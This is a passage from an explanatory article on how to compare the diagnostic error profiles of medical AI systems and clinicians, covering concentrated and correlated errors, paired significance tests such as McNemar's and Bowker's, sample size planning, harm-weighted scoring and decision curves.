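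That spread overstates the problem. The sorting method uses the model's predictions, so it can group together images that the model classifies as enlarged, and in such a group sensitivity is bound to be high and specificity low. The group with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of 0.02. The AUC is less affected by this, and only one group's AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

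The groups were still of some use. One of the worst included many patients with pacemakers, which suggested that pacemakers misled the model. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to do better on that group, and its balanced accuracy on a small set of pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. In another group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about a tenth of the enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a specialist, which a hospital can do without knowing why the model fails. They found no explanation for the errors in some groups.

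Hospitals often can't check whether errors are concentrated by camera, image quality or even patient age, because they have no record of these features. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, estimate such features from the image itself, after calibrating the estimates on a small set of images with complete records. They then use the estimated groups to train models to do better on the worst one, but finding a weak group does not always make it possible to fix it. One training method raised accuracy for the worst group of skin images from 39.1% to 49.4%. Another, used on chest X-rays, lowered accuracy for the worst group from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy over all patients from 89.5% to 81.0%.

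Groups also overlap, so the obvious explanation for a high error rate may be wrong. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines a mammogram model, accounting for the links between age, race, breast density and visible findings. Architectural distortion, in which the tissue looks pulled out of shape without a clear lump, still raised the risk of a missed abnormality. Breast density affected false positives but not misses. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends routinely reporting results by subgroup, because many failures appear only in a breakdown by features such as tumour type, earlier treatment or scanner.

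The same search is much harder to do for a clinician's errors. The smallest group that Bissoto and colleagues found held 223 images, or 1% of the test set. A radiologist who read 400 of the images would see about four from that group, far too few to reveal a weakness. If a study reports concentrated errors for the AI but none for the clinician, the most likely reason is that the clinician read too few images for anyone to find them.

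### Cases that fail every time

Some errors are concentrated in the same few patients, whoever makes the diagnosis. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, asked eight pathologists to examine 115 throat biopsy slides, once with an AI's suggestion and once without. With the AI, they missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings of slides with invasive cancer. The AI was also wrong in 19 of these misses, all of which involved the same six slides. It had marked its answers on all six as low-confidence. The slides also looked unusual. Some had tissue that was crushed or cut at an awkward angle, and one had cancer growing beneath a normal surface.

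Part of this clustering is automatic. The AI's sensitivity implies that it missed six of the 39 cancers, so any misses the pathologists shared with it had to be on those six slides. The pathologists' miss rates are more informative. They missed the cancer in 19 of 48 readings of those six slides (40%), but in only 16 of 264 readings of the other slides with cancer (6%).

The AI did not cause all 19 misses either. The same pathologist had found the cancer without the AI in only five of them, on four of the six slides. The other 14 were misses with or without the AI, which suggests that these slides are hard for people as well. Across all the cancer slides, misses fell from about 54 without the AI to 35 with it. The five misses that occurred only with the AI are still worrying, because less experienced pathologists followed it despite the low-confidence label. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues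 propose a pop-up warning for such cases. Doctors learn to ignore frequent alerts, so its effect would depend on how often it appeared.

A few cases can also produce an alarming error rate. A study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, became known for finding that it under-rated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. According to *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), this was 33 of 64 answers, all to variations on four case descriptions, two of a severe asthma attack and two of ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The failures are real, but they are weak evidence of how the service handles strokes or heart attacks. Any study that runs the same cases repeatedly should therefore report how many different cases failed as well as how many answers.

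### One system's error in many hospitals

If an AI's errors are concentrated, its users can learn what to check, and its maker can correct the errors everywhere with one update. Engineers can also rerun the same case as often as they like. Clinicians are harder to study this way. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites research linking doctors' errors to fatigue, burnout and the diagnoses they have seen recently, so a doctor who misdiagnoses a patient today might diagnose the same patient correctly next week.

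The drawback is that every hospital using the system has the same blind spot. The fictional clinician's habit of diagnosing pneumonia affects only that clinician's patients, and a colleague may notice it. Using one AI in 100 hospitals makes second opinions much less useful, even though it doesn't raise the error rate for the average patient. Of 1,000 people with an embolism, the AI would classify 275 as healthy. If those 275 went to another hospital, a diagnostician with the same error rate but independent errors would classify about 76 of them as healthy, while the same AI, given the same information, would classify all 275 as healthy again.

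*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the general version of this argument. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave everyone worse off, because its failures coincide. In principle, hospitals could avoid this by buying different systems, since many equally accurate models disagree about individual patients. How well that works depends on whether the available systems make different errors.

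The evidence so far suggests that different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to general multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore give less varied second opinions.

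Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found something similar with real patients. They gave 32 difficult cases, mostly from orthopaedics, to seven publicly available AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. All seven failed the same 11 cases. If their errors were independent, one would expect about six such cases, given each system's failure rate. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture.

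Some of this overlap may arise only because certain cases are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two unrelated models will agree more than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Sharma and colleagues chose their cases because they expected AI to fail them, and they tested no physicians, who might have failed many of the same ones. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option, which is harder to explain by difficulty alone. But several of the wrong options were mistakes the systems had already made when answering in free text.

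In psychiatric emergencies, the models' stated reasons were also similar. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the chatbots under-rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by one level. In these cases, they often identified that the patient was deteriorating badly, but advised an assessment within a day or two because the patient had no active suicide plan or was not violent. The error is uncommon, but a patient who tried a second chatbot might well get the same reasoning.

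Programs made for a single task can share a weakness too. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, tested lung-scan programs from two manufacturers on 100 nodules. One program missed 13 nodules, 12 of which were ground-glass nodules, faint hazy patches that can be an early form of cancer. The other missed 14, including 11 ground-glass nodules. Liang and colleagues recommend that radiologists check for these patches themselves, which is manageable because the weakness is so specific. They place the blind spot at a particular density, but they measured density only in the missed nodules, so the programs may also have found some that were equally faint. Both programs missed one nodule that lay against the chest wall, but because the misses are counted separately for each program, it is unclear how many of the others a second program would have caught.

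## Testing whether two error profiles really differ

A test of whether the AI and the clinician really differ depends on how often they were wrong about the same patient, which two confusion matrices don't show. Of the 80 fictional patients with pneumonia, the clinician recognised 74 and the AI 66. If the clinician recognised everyone the AI did, the clinician alone was right about eight patients and the AI alone about none. If they never missed the same patient, the clinician alone was right about 14 and the AI alone about six.

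The clinician leads by eight either way. But if the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as eight to nothing would occur about once in 128 comparisons, and one at least as uneven as 14 to six about once in nine. This probability is the p-value, so the same two matrices can give p = 0.008 or p = 0.12. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

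A test for two separate groups of 80 patients gives p = 0.06 in both of these situations, so it can't distinguish them. Penn State's *Advanced Topics I* explains that such a test adds the uncertainty of the two results, which is correct only if they are independent. Two diagnosticians' answers about the same patients are rarely independent, because a patient who is hard for one to diagnose is often hard for the other.

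### McNemar's test

The usual solution is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, the cases that one diagnostician gets right and the other gets wrong. Cases that both get right or both get wrong change the two scores equally, so they don't affect the difference. If the two diagnosticians are equally accurate, each discordant pair is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that this many tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

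MIRA's accuracy of 87.8% and the four board-certified physicians' 78.1% come from the same 311 cases. Together with the discordant pairs that Ferber and colleagues report, these percentages give the whole table:

| | Physicians right | Physicians wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 | 273 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Total | 243 | 68 | 311 |

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) warns against mistaking such a table for an ordinary confusion matrix. The table's rows and columns compare two diagnosticians with each other, so the 18 and the 48 are not false positives and false negatives.

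Of the 66 discordant pairs, 48 favour MIRA. The probability that 66 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least as uneven as 48 to 18 is 0.0003. With this many pairs, a good approximation is to divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. This gives 30/√66, or about 3.7, and any value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

The best estimate of MIRA's advantage, which the p-value doesn't provide, is 30 cases in 311, or 9.6 percentage points. Penn State's formula for paired data gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.6 to 14.7 points. MIRA's overall advantage over these physicians in this simulated setting is therefore established, but its size is uncertain.

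### Eight diseases, eight tests

The same test for each disease gives a much weaker result:

| Disease | Cases | Only MIRA right | Only physicians right | p | p after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 | 0.31 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.44 |
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 | 0.23 | 1 |
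| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is necessary because running eight tests increases the risk of a false alarm. If no disease showed a real difference and each test had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one would be about 34%. Ferber and colleagues used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next smallest by seven, and so on. No corrected value may be lower than the previous one or higher than 1. The paper's main text gives the pancreatitis result as p < 0.05, which is true only before correction.

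With eight tests, a disease whose discordant pairs all go in the same direction needs at least nine of them for the difference to remain significant after correction. In another comparison, there were ten pancreatitis cases in which the physicians missed fewer of the scans in the hospital record than MIRA did, and none in which MIRA missed fewer. This gives p = 0.002, or 0.016 after correction.

The p-values depend slightly on which version of McNemar's test is used. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference. The exact version, which Ferber and colleagues used, is too cautious. Its false-alarm rate is allowed to reach 5% but never exceeded 3.7%, so it also misses more real differences. Fagerland and colleagues prefer the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of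 the observed split and whose false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios. It lowers the p-value to 0.021 for pancreatitis and 0.031 for appendicitis. After Holm's correction, these become 0.17 and 0.22, so the conclusion is the same.

The table is also quite compatible with MIRA having the same relative advantage in every disease. An approximate test of whether the eight splits differ from one another by more than chance gives p = 0.6, so we can't conclude that MIRA is better at pancreatitis and only equal elsewhere. The equal scores on pancreatic cancer don't show equal skill either, because with only 21 cases the interval for the difference runs from about 23 points in the physicians' favour to 23 in MIRA's.

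Pancreatitis is still the disease where a real difference is most likely. In the comparison with the other group of physicians, most of them residents, there were 15 pancreatitis cases that only MIRA got right and one that only the physicians got right. This difference did remain significant after correction (p = 0.004). It doesn't independently confirm the earlier result, because both comparisons used the same patients and the same answers from MIRA. Part of MIRA's lead may also come from the ordering screen.

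### Comparing whole matrices

McNemar's test doesn't take into account which wrong diagnosis was given. If MIRA diagnosed a pulmonary embolism as pneumonia and the physician diagnosed it as a urinary tract infection, the case would count among the 20 that both got wrong, just as it would if they had given the same wrong answer. Two diagnosticians could therefore have very different error profiles even if the discordant pairs were evenly split.

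Bowker's test and the Stuart–Maxwell test both extend McNemar's test to tables with more than two categories. The manual page *symmetry*, for the statistics program Stata, gives the formulas. Bowker's test compares the two opposite cells for each pair of categories, such as pneumonia called heart failure and heart failure called pneumonia. It squares the difference between the two counts, divides by their sum, and adds up the results for all pairs. The Stuart–Maxwell test compares each row total with the matching column total, allowing for the way each error adds to one column's total and takes away from another's.

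Applied to one diagnostician's confusion matrix, Bowker's test checks whether mistakes are as common in one direction as in the other. The Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether the diagnostician gives each diagnosis about as often as it occurs, which is balance in the sense of matching totals. The results for the fictional clinician and AI are:

| | Bowker's statistic | p | Stuart–Maxwell statistic | p |
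| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician | 30.3 | 0.00003 | 30.2 | 0.000001 |
| AI | 8.2 | 0.22 | 8.2 | 0.043 |

Most of the clinician's Bowker statistic, 24.5 of the 30.3, comes from diagnosing pneumonia in 30 healthy people while calling only two people with pneumonia healthy. Bowker's test finds no significant imbalance in the AI's errors, even though the AI recognises barely half of the embolisms. The AI's misses are spread over several cells, and the test has little power when a few dozen errors are divided among six comparisons. The Stuart–Maxwell test makes only three independent comparisons and barely detects that the AI diagnoses too few embolisms.

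A significant result from either test does not necessarily reflect badly on the diagnostician, because unequal group sizes can also produce unequal error counts. With 200 healthy people and 80 with pneumonia, a diagnostician who mistook 5% of each group for the other would diagnose pneumonia in ten healthy people and call four people with pneumonia healthy. The p-values in the table's two rows also cannot show that the clinician and the AI differ, because each row compares only one diagnostician with the reference diagnoses.

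To compare the clinician with the AI, the table needs the clinician's answers as rows and the AI's as columns. Bowker's test then checks whether their disagreements lean in one direction, and the Stuart–Maxwell test checks whether they give each diagnosis equally often. *Inter-rater agreement in the assessment of abnormal chest X-ray findings for tuberculosis* describes using Bowker's test this way for two people reading the same X-rays. A high p-value doesn't mean that the two agree. In an example from Penn State's course, the film critics Siskel and Ebert disagreed about 59 of 160 films, but so evenly in both directions that Bowker's test gives p = 0.90.

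This table has no reference diagnoses, so it can't show who was right. That requires a separate table for each reference diagnosis. For example, the table for the 40 people with an embolism would cross-tabulate the clinician's four possible answers with the AI's. A Stuart–Maxwell test on that table checks whether the embolism rows of the two confusion matrices differ by more than chance would explain. Each patient appears in only one table, so the four test statistics can be added to test whether the full matrices differ.

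Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, use the same stack of tables to calculate confidence intervals for the difference between two methods on the Matthews correlation coefficient. On this summary of a confusion matrix, one means perfect agreement with the reference and zero means no better than chance. The intervals are useful, but a single number is a poor summary of an error profile. In its standard form for several categories, the coefficient is 0.79 for the fictional clinician and 0.77 for the AI, despite their very different error profiles. Another version that Tamura and colleagues examine depends only on accuracy, so it would be identical for the two.

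Such tests are rare because the stack of tables grows quickly with the number of categories. Four categories make 64 cells. MIRA's eight diseases, with an extra column for any other answer, would make 648 cells for 311 patients. Most cells would be empty, and the usual formulas are unreliable when counts are that small.

A permutation test avoids this problem. It swaps the AI's and the clinician's answers for about half the patients, chosen at random, and measures how much the two confusion matrices then differ. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled differences at least as large as the real one. Ferber and colleagues used this kind of swapping to compare the procedures that MIRA and the physicians ordered. It would work equally well for their wrong diagnoses, once someone had sorted these into categories.

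### Categories with very few cases

In *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports* (Farias, Reckziegel and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a team of health researchers read 29 Brazilian breast imaging reports and recorded which of four findings each report mentioned, without making a diagnosis. For microcalcifications, tiny deposits that can be an early sign of cancer, sensitivity was 100% for the AI and 0% for the researchers.

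Only one report mentioned the finding, which the AI recorded and the researchers overlooked. This establishes little, because the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 2.5% to 100% for the AI and from 0% to 97.5% for the researchers.

These are exact intervals, which include every sensitivity that the result doesn't rule out at the 5% level. The Wilson interval, which Ferber and colleagues used for accuracy, is an approximation that is usually narrower. The simplest textbook formula fails completely here, because it gives an interval of 100% to 100% whenever every case is right. The table shows how the lower limit rises with the number of cases if a diagnostician gets all of them right:

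| Cases, all diagnosed correctly | Exact lower limit | Wilson lower limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% | 20.7% |
| 5 | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| 100 | 96.4% | 96.3% |

The one microcalcification also determines who scores higher in the study's main comparison. Farias and colleagues calculated an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, for each of the four findings and averaged the scores with equal weight. The AI averaged 0.91 and the researchers 0.72. Without microcalcifications, the averages would be 0.99 and 0.96. If the researchers had noticed that single mention, their average would have been about 0.97, higher than the AI's.

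The researchers made errors in four reports that the AI got right, and the AI made errors in one that they got right. In a paired test, that split gives p = 0.38, which is weak evidence of a difference. The reference was also the researchers' own work, corrected only where the AI disagreed with it, so any error that both made counts as correct.

Intervals also help with larger categories, but judging a difference by whether two intervals overlap can mislead. In pancreatitis, the Wilson interval is 84% to 99% for MIRA and 64% to 88% for the board-certified physicians. These intervals overlap, yet the paired test gave p = 0.039 before correction. Separate intervals ignore the pairing, so a study should also report an interval for the difference, which for pancreatitis is roughly 4 to 30 percentage points.

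### Repeated runs and repeated readers

All these tests assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. A language model can give different answers to the same case, so researchers often run it several times. For example, Bao and colleagues' agent gave 645 answers on cholecystitis from only 129 admissions. If the answers to the same case were correlated at 0.8, the 645 would carry about as much information as 154 independent ones. Entering all 645 in McNemar's test would make a chance difference look convincing.

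A single run is enough for a fair test of average accuracy, as long as the random variation in the model's answers is independent between cases. Ferber and colleagues did each analysis once, with MIRA's model set to vary its answers as little as possible. But one run can't show which errors would happen again. If the model misdiagnoses a patient in five runs out of five, the error belongs to a blind spot, but two out of five may only mean the case is borderline. Repeated runs are therefore most useful for studying the error profile. For the comparison with clinicians, researchers should either average the runs for each patient or decide in advance which run counts, because picking the best run afterwards favours the AI.

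When cases come in groups, a cluster bootstrap gives intervals that better reflect the uncertainty. A computer draws whole groups at random, with repeats, until it has as many groups as the original study, then recalculates the result. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of results form the interval. Ferber and colleagues did this for the constructed admission cases, drawing templates instead of patients. MIRA correctly sent home 14 of 20 embolism patients (70%), and the bootstrap interval for that proportion was 43% to 94%. If these were 20 unrelated patients, the exact interval would be 46% to 88%.

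Pooled studies have the same problem. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined 76 tables of results from 28 studies, treating them as independent even when several came from the same study. The pooled sensitivity was 89%, with an interval of 87% to 90%. With one table per study, the interval widened to 88% to 93%. The estimate also rose to 91%, because Lu and colleagues kept the best table from each study.

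Cases are also grouped by clinician, because each clinician's habits affect all the cases they read. Ferber and colleagues gave each of the four board-certified physicians a different quarter of the 311 cases. The p-value of 0.0003 assumes that the cases are independent, so it applies only to these four physicians. If the physicians were the unit of analysis, even a lead for MIRA over all four would give p = 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. Adding more cases would not make up for having only four physicians. Because no two physicians read the same case, it is also hard to tell a weak physician from a difficult set of cases.

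### How many cases are enough

The number of cases needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected and on how often only one side is right. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of a significant result if the clinicians' sensitivity for one disease is really 80% and the AI's is 90%. They expect only the AI to be right in 15% of cases and only the clinicians in 5%, so 20% of the pairs will be discordant.

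Call the difference d and the discordant share s. The standard formula for the number of cases is

N = (1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²))² / d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. With d = 0.10 and s = 0.20, the part in brackets is about 1.24. Squaring it and dividing by 0.01 gives about 155 cases of the disease.

That calculation is for a single test. Correcting for eight tests, one per disease, raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.73, so each disease needs about 250 cases, or 2,000 in total. No disease in the MIRA comparison had more than 45. With 45 cases and the same assumptions, the chance of detecting a real ten-point difference after correction is only about 10%. The comparison was therefore likely to find no significant differences by disease, whether or not MIRA's advantage varied.

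The discordant share is the hardest of these numbers to guess, and it strongly affects the required sample size. If 30% of pairs were discordant instead of 20%, each disease would need about 380 cases. A small pilot study can provide an estimate of this share. Planning around the largest difference in an earlier study is risky, because the largest of eight observed differences is probably an overestimate. The exact version of McNemar's test also requires somewhat more cases than the formula gives. In Fagerland and colleagues' scenarios with a 15-point difference, the exact test required an average of 113 pairs for an 80% chance of detection, compared with 104 for the mid-p version.

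Studies of rare diseases need far more patients. In the fictional clinic where ten in 1,000 people have an embolism, researchers would need about 25,000 consecutive patients to find 250 embolisms. They could instead add known cases from hospital records, which is fine for comparing sensitivity if the added cases resemble the usual ones. They could also choose one disease as the main comparison before the study and treat the rest as exploratory. If they chose embolism, 155 cases would be enough.

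## Weighing errors by the harm they do

Even after a test has shown that two error profiles differ, a hospital still has to decide which one it prefers. A p-value can't help with that, because the tests count a needless course of antibiotics and an untreated clot as one error each. Harm weights can help, because they rate how bad each kind of error is relative to the others. A full set of weights forms a table of the same shape as the confusion matrix, with zeros on the diagonal. For the 400 fictional patients, it might look like this:

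| Reference diagnosis | Called healthy | Called pneumonia | Called heart failure | Called embolism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Heart failure | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Embolism | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

To score a diagnostician, multiply each cell of the matrix by the weight in the same position and add up the results:

| Error | Weight | Clinician's errors | Clinician's harm | AI's errors | AI's harm |
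| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarm | 1 | 40 | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong disease | 2 | 15 | 30 | 21 | 42 |
| Missed pneumonia or heart failure | 5 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| Missed embolism | 20 | 1 | 20 | 11 | 220 |
| Total | | 60 | 110 | 60 | 354 |

The clinician scored 110 and the AI 354, though both made 60 errors. More than 60% of the AI's score comes from the 11 people with an embolism whom it called healthy. Because so few cases contribute so much, the score is less stable than accuracy. If the AI had recognised three of the 11, its score would have fallen by 60 and its accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point.

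The weights are guesses, so it helps to know how far off they must be to change the result. The AI raises 28 fewer false alarms than the clinician, but it names the wrong disease six more times, misses 12 more cases of pneumonia or heart failure and misses ten more embolisms. Those extra errors add 272 to its score. With the other weights unchanged, the AI has the lower score only if a false alarm weighs more than 272/28, or about 9.7. That would make a false alarm almost twice as bad as a missed pneumonia, which few doctors would accept. The clinician has the lower score under any weights that make a false alarm the least serious error, because the AI makes one additional, more serious error for each false alarm it avoids.

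The mix of patients can change the result even when the weights stay the same. Among 1,000 people, 950 of them healthy, the clinician's expected harm score is about 208 and the AI's is about 143. With these weights and error rates, the AI has the lower harm score once more than about 91% of people are healthy. A harm score from a test set with many ill patients is therefore a poor guide to a clinic where most people are well.

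The balance also differs between diseases, which the total doesn't show. In the mostly healthy clinic, the AI avoids about 119 false alarms for pneumonia but adds about eight points in missed cases. For embolism, it avoids only five false alarms and adds 50 points. Like the counts, the weights support keeping the AI's strict threshold for pneumonia and lowering the one for embolism.

A good way to catch a bad weight is to score a method that takes no skill, such as giving every patient the same diagnosis. Calling all 400 patients healthy scores 1,600, which is appropriately high. But diagnosing them all with pneumonia scores only 440, not far above the AI. One reason is that mistaking an embolism for another disease has a weight of 2, which is low for an error that can leave a clot untreated. Raising that weight to 10 gives scores of 760 for diagnosing everyone with pneumonia, 418 for the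 AI and 142 for the clinician.

### Penalty points for retinal scans

In 2018, researchers weighted the errors of AI systems and clinicians in at least two studies of retinal scans. De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues (2018), in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease*, tested a system from the AI company DeepMind on 997 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system and eight experts chose one of four levels of urgency for each patient. For patients with abnormal new blood vessels behind the retina, which can destroy sight quickly, the penalty for a wrong choice was roughly the number of weeks that treatment would be delayed, or 100 if the hospital would not have called the patient back. De Fauw and colleagues set the other penalties relative to these and penalized too much urgency less than too little.

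Tying penalty points to weeks of delay lets outsiders check them. The system had a lower average penalty than any of the experts. De Fauw and colleagues then adjusted its decisions to minimise the penalty, which lowered it further. The first result is the fairer comparison, because the experts were asked to choose a referral, not to minimise penalty points.

In the other study, by Kermany and colleagues, weighting reversed the ranking. Shen and colleagues report that the AI was slightly more accurate than the average of six experts (96.6% against 95.9%) but had a higher weighted error (6.6% against 4.8%). It had higher specificity than the experts' average but lower sensitivity, so relatively more of its errors were missed cases, which were weighted most heavily. The experts' weighted errors ranged from 0.4% to 10.5%, so the AI still did better than at least one of them.

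### Acid-base disorders in intensive care

Gulen and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a group of three intensive-care physicians, who had 6, 12 and 20 years of experience in intensive care. The study enrolled 50 consecutive patients in one Turkish hospital in August and September 2025 and used each patient's first suitable blood sample. GPT-4o received the results with a summary of the case, including the reason for admission, ventilator settings and other laboratory values. An expert panel that could not see the answers from GPT-4o or the physicians set the reference diagnosis.

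| | Physicians | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnoses | 41 of 50 (82%) | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Mixed disorder called normal | 0 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Mixed disorder called single | 1 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Other patients called mixed | 7 of 26 | 3 of 26 |
| Remaining errors | 1 | 2 |
| Mean harm score per patient | 0.064 | 0.184 |

The difference in accuracy is not significant (p = 0.27). GPT-4o missed more mixed disorders partly because it missed the respiratory component in 4 of the 34 patients who had one, while the physicians recognised it in all 34.

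Gulen and colleagues gave the highest weight to calling a mixed disorder normal, the next highest to calling it a single disorder, and the lowest to confusing disorders of the same class. Mean harm was 0.12 higher for GPT-4o than for the physicians (95% interval 0.032 to 0.220, p = 0.026). GPT-4o made more errors than the physicians, and its errors were also more harmful on average, at about 0.66 per error against 0.36.

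The authors chose these weights themselves and state that they did so in advance, but the article's main text ranks the weights without giving their values. The ranking also leaves out unnecessary diagnoses of a mixed disorder, which made up seven of the physicians' nine errors.

The error counts allow a comparison without the missing values. Compared with the physicians, GPT-4o called four more mixed disorders normal and four more single, made one more error of another kind, and diagnosed a mixed disorder unnecessarily in four fewer cases. The physicians therefore have the lower score unless one unnecessary diagnosis of a mixed disorder is worse than a false "normal" and a false "single" combined. That would be hard to defend, so the choice of weights is not the study's main weakness.

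The small sample is a bigger problem. Gulen and colleagues report that the rate of false "normal" answers differed significantly from zero (p = 0.0015), but a single such answer is enough to show that. Their p-value is what a test against a rate of 50% would give. The useful comparison is with the physicians on the same patients, where all four discordant pairs favour the physicians, giving p = 0.125.

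The evidence that GPT-4o recognised fewer mixed disorders is stronger. The physicians recognised 23 and GPT-4o 15, which gives a p-value of 0.008 if GPT-4o also missed the one patient the physicians missed, and 0.02 if it didn't. Neither p-value is adjusted for the number of tests in the study. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its error rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Net benefit and decision curves

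Most doctors would struggle to say how many times worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy. They can more easily say how likely cancer must be before they would do the biopsy, and the ratio can be worked out from that. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer, and so would biopsy a patient whose risk is at least 10%. At a 10% risk, nine biopsies are unnecessary for every cancer found, so the doctor is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

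In general, a treatment threshold of p implies that a missed case weighs (1 − p)/p times as much as a false alarm. The fictional weights can also be checked by converting them to thresholds. Weighing a missed embolism 20 times as heavily as a false alarm implies treating for embolism once its probability exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A weight of 5 for pneumonia implies a threshold of 1 in 6, or about 17%. A doctor who finds either threshold absurd should change the corresponding weight.

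Net benefit uses this ratio to combine true and false positives into one number:

Net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × p/(1 − p)

N is the number of people tested. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven ill people in every 100 with no false positives at all. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually with one line for treating everyone and another for treating nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero. For pneumonia in the 400 fictional patients, some points on the curves are:

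| Threshold for treating | A missed case is as bad as | Treat everyone | Clinician | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 false positives | 15.8 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 10% | 9 false positives | 11.1 | 17.4 | 16.1 |
| 25% | 3 false positives | −6.7 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 40% | 1.5 false positives | −33.3 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

The last three columns give net benefit per 100 people. The curves cross at 25% because the clinician finds eight more cases than the AI but has 24 more false positives, which is three for each extra case. A doctor who would give antibiotics at a probability below 25% should therefore prefer the clinician's diagnoses, while one who would give them only at a higher probability should prefer the AI's. For embolism, the curves never cross, because the clinician finds 14 more cases with one fewer false positive.

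The comparison also depends on prevalence. In the clinic where 950 of 1,000 people are healthy, the curves for pneumonia cross at a threshold of less than 2%, so nearly every doctor should prefer the AI for that disease. Researchers who choose their own ratio of ill to healthy people need to use the clinic's prevalence in the calculation. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts the method to such studies.

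Decision curves can unfairly favor an AI that gives probabilities over a clinician who gives yes-or-no answers. Researchers reclassify the AI's patients as positive or negative at each threshold, so its operating point can change along the curve. The clinician answered only once, so their operating point stays the same, although in practice a clinician would probably also be slower to recommend a biopsy to a patient they knew dreaded it.

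The AI's probabilities also have to be accurate. If someone divided them all by ten, its ROC curve would stay the same. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would hear that his risk was 4% and might decline the biopsy, so net benefit would fall.

Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance matters little when choosing between options. For example, someone hurrying home should take the bus route that has been quicker on average, even if the difference isn't significant. This is reasonable when the decision can't wait. But a hospital that may replace its current practice can often collect more cases first. To decide whether to collect them, it needs to know how uncertain the net benefit is. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) describes how to calculate confidence intervals for the net benefit.

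Net benefit deals with one disease at a time, which is its main limitation for comparing error profiles. A missed embolism counts the same whether the patient is called healthy or diagnosed with pneumonia, so a comparison across several diseases still needs a table of weights.

### Harm from omissions

A missed diagnosis does harm when the patient doesn't get the care they need, such as a scan or a prescription. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured this kind of harm in advice on managing patients. They built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, along with 1,000 variants. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions (4,249 in all) by how much harm could come from taking an inappropriate action or leaving out an appropriate one.

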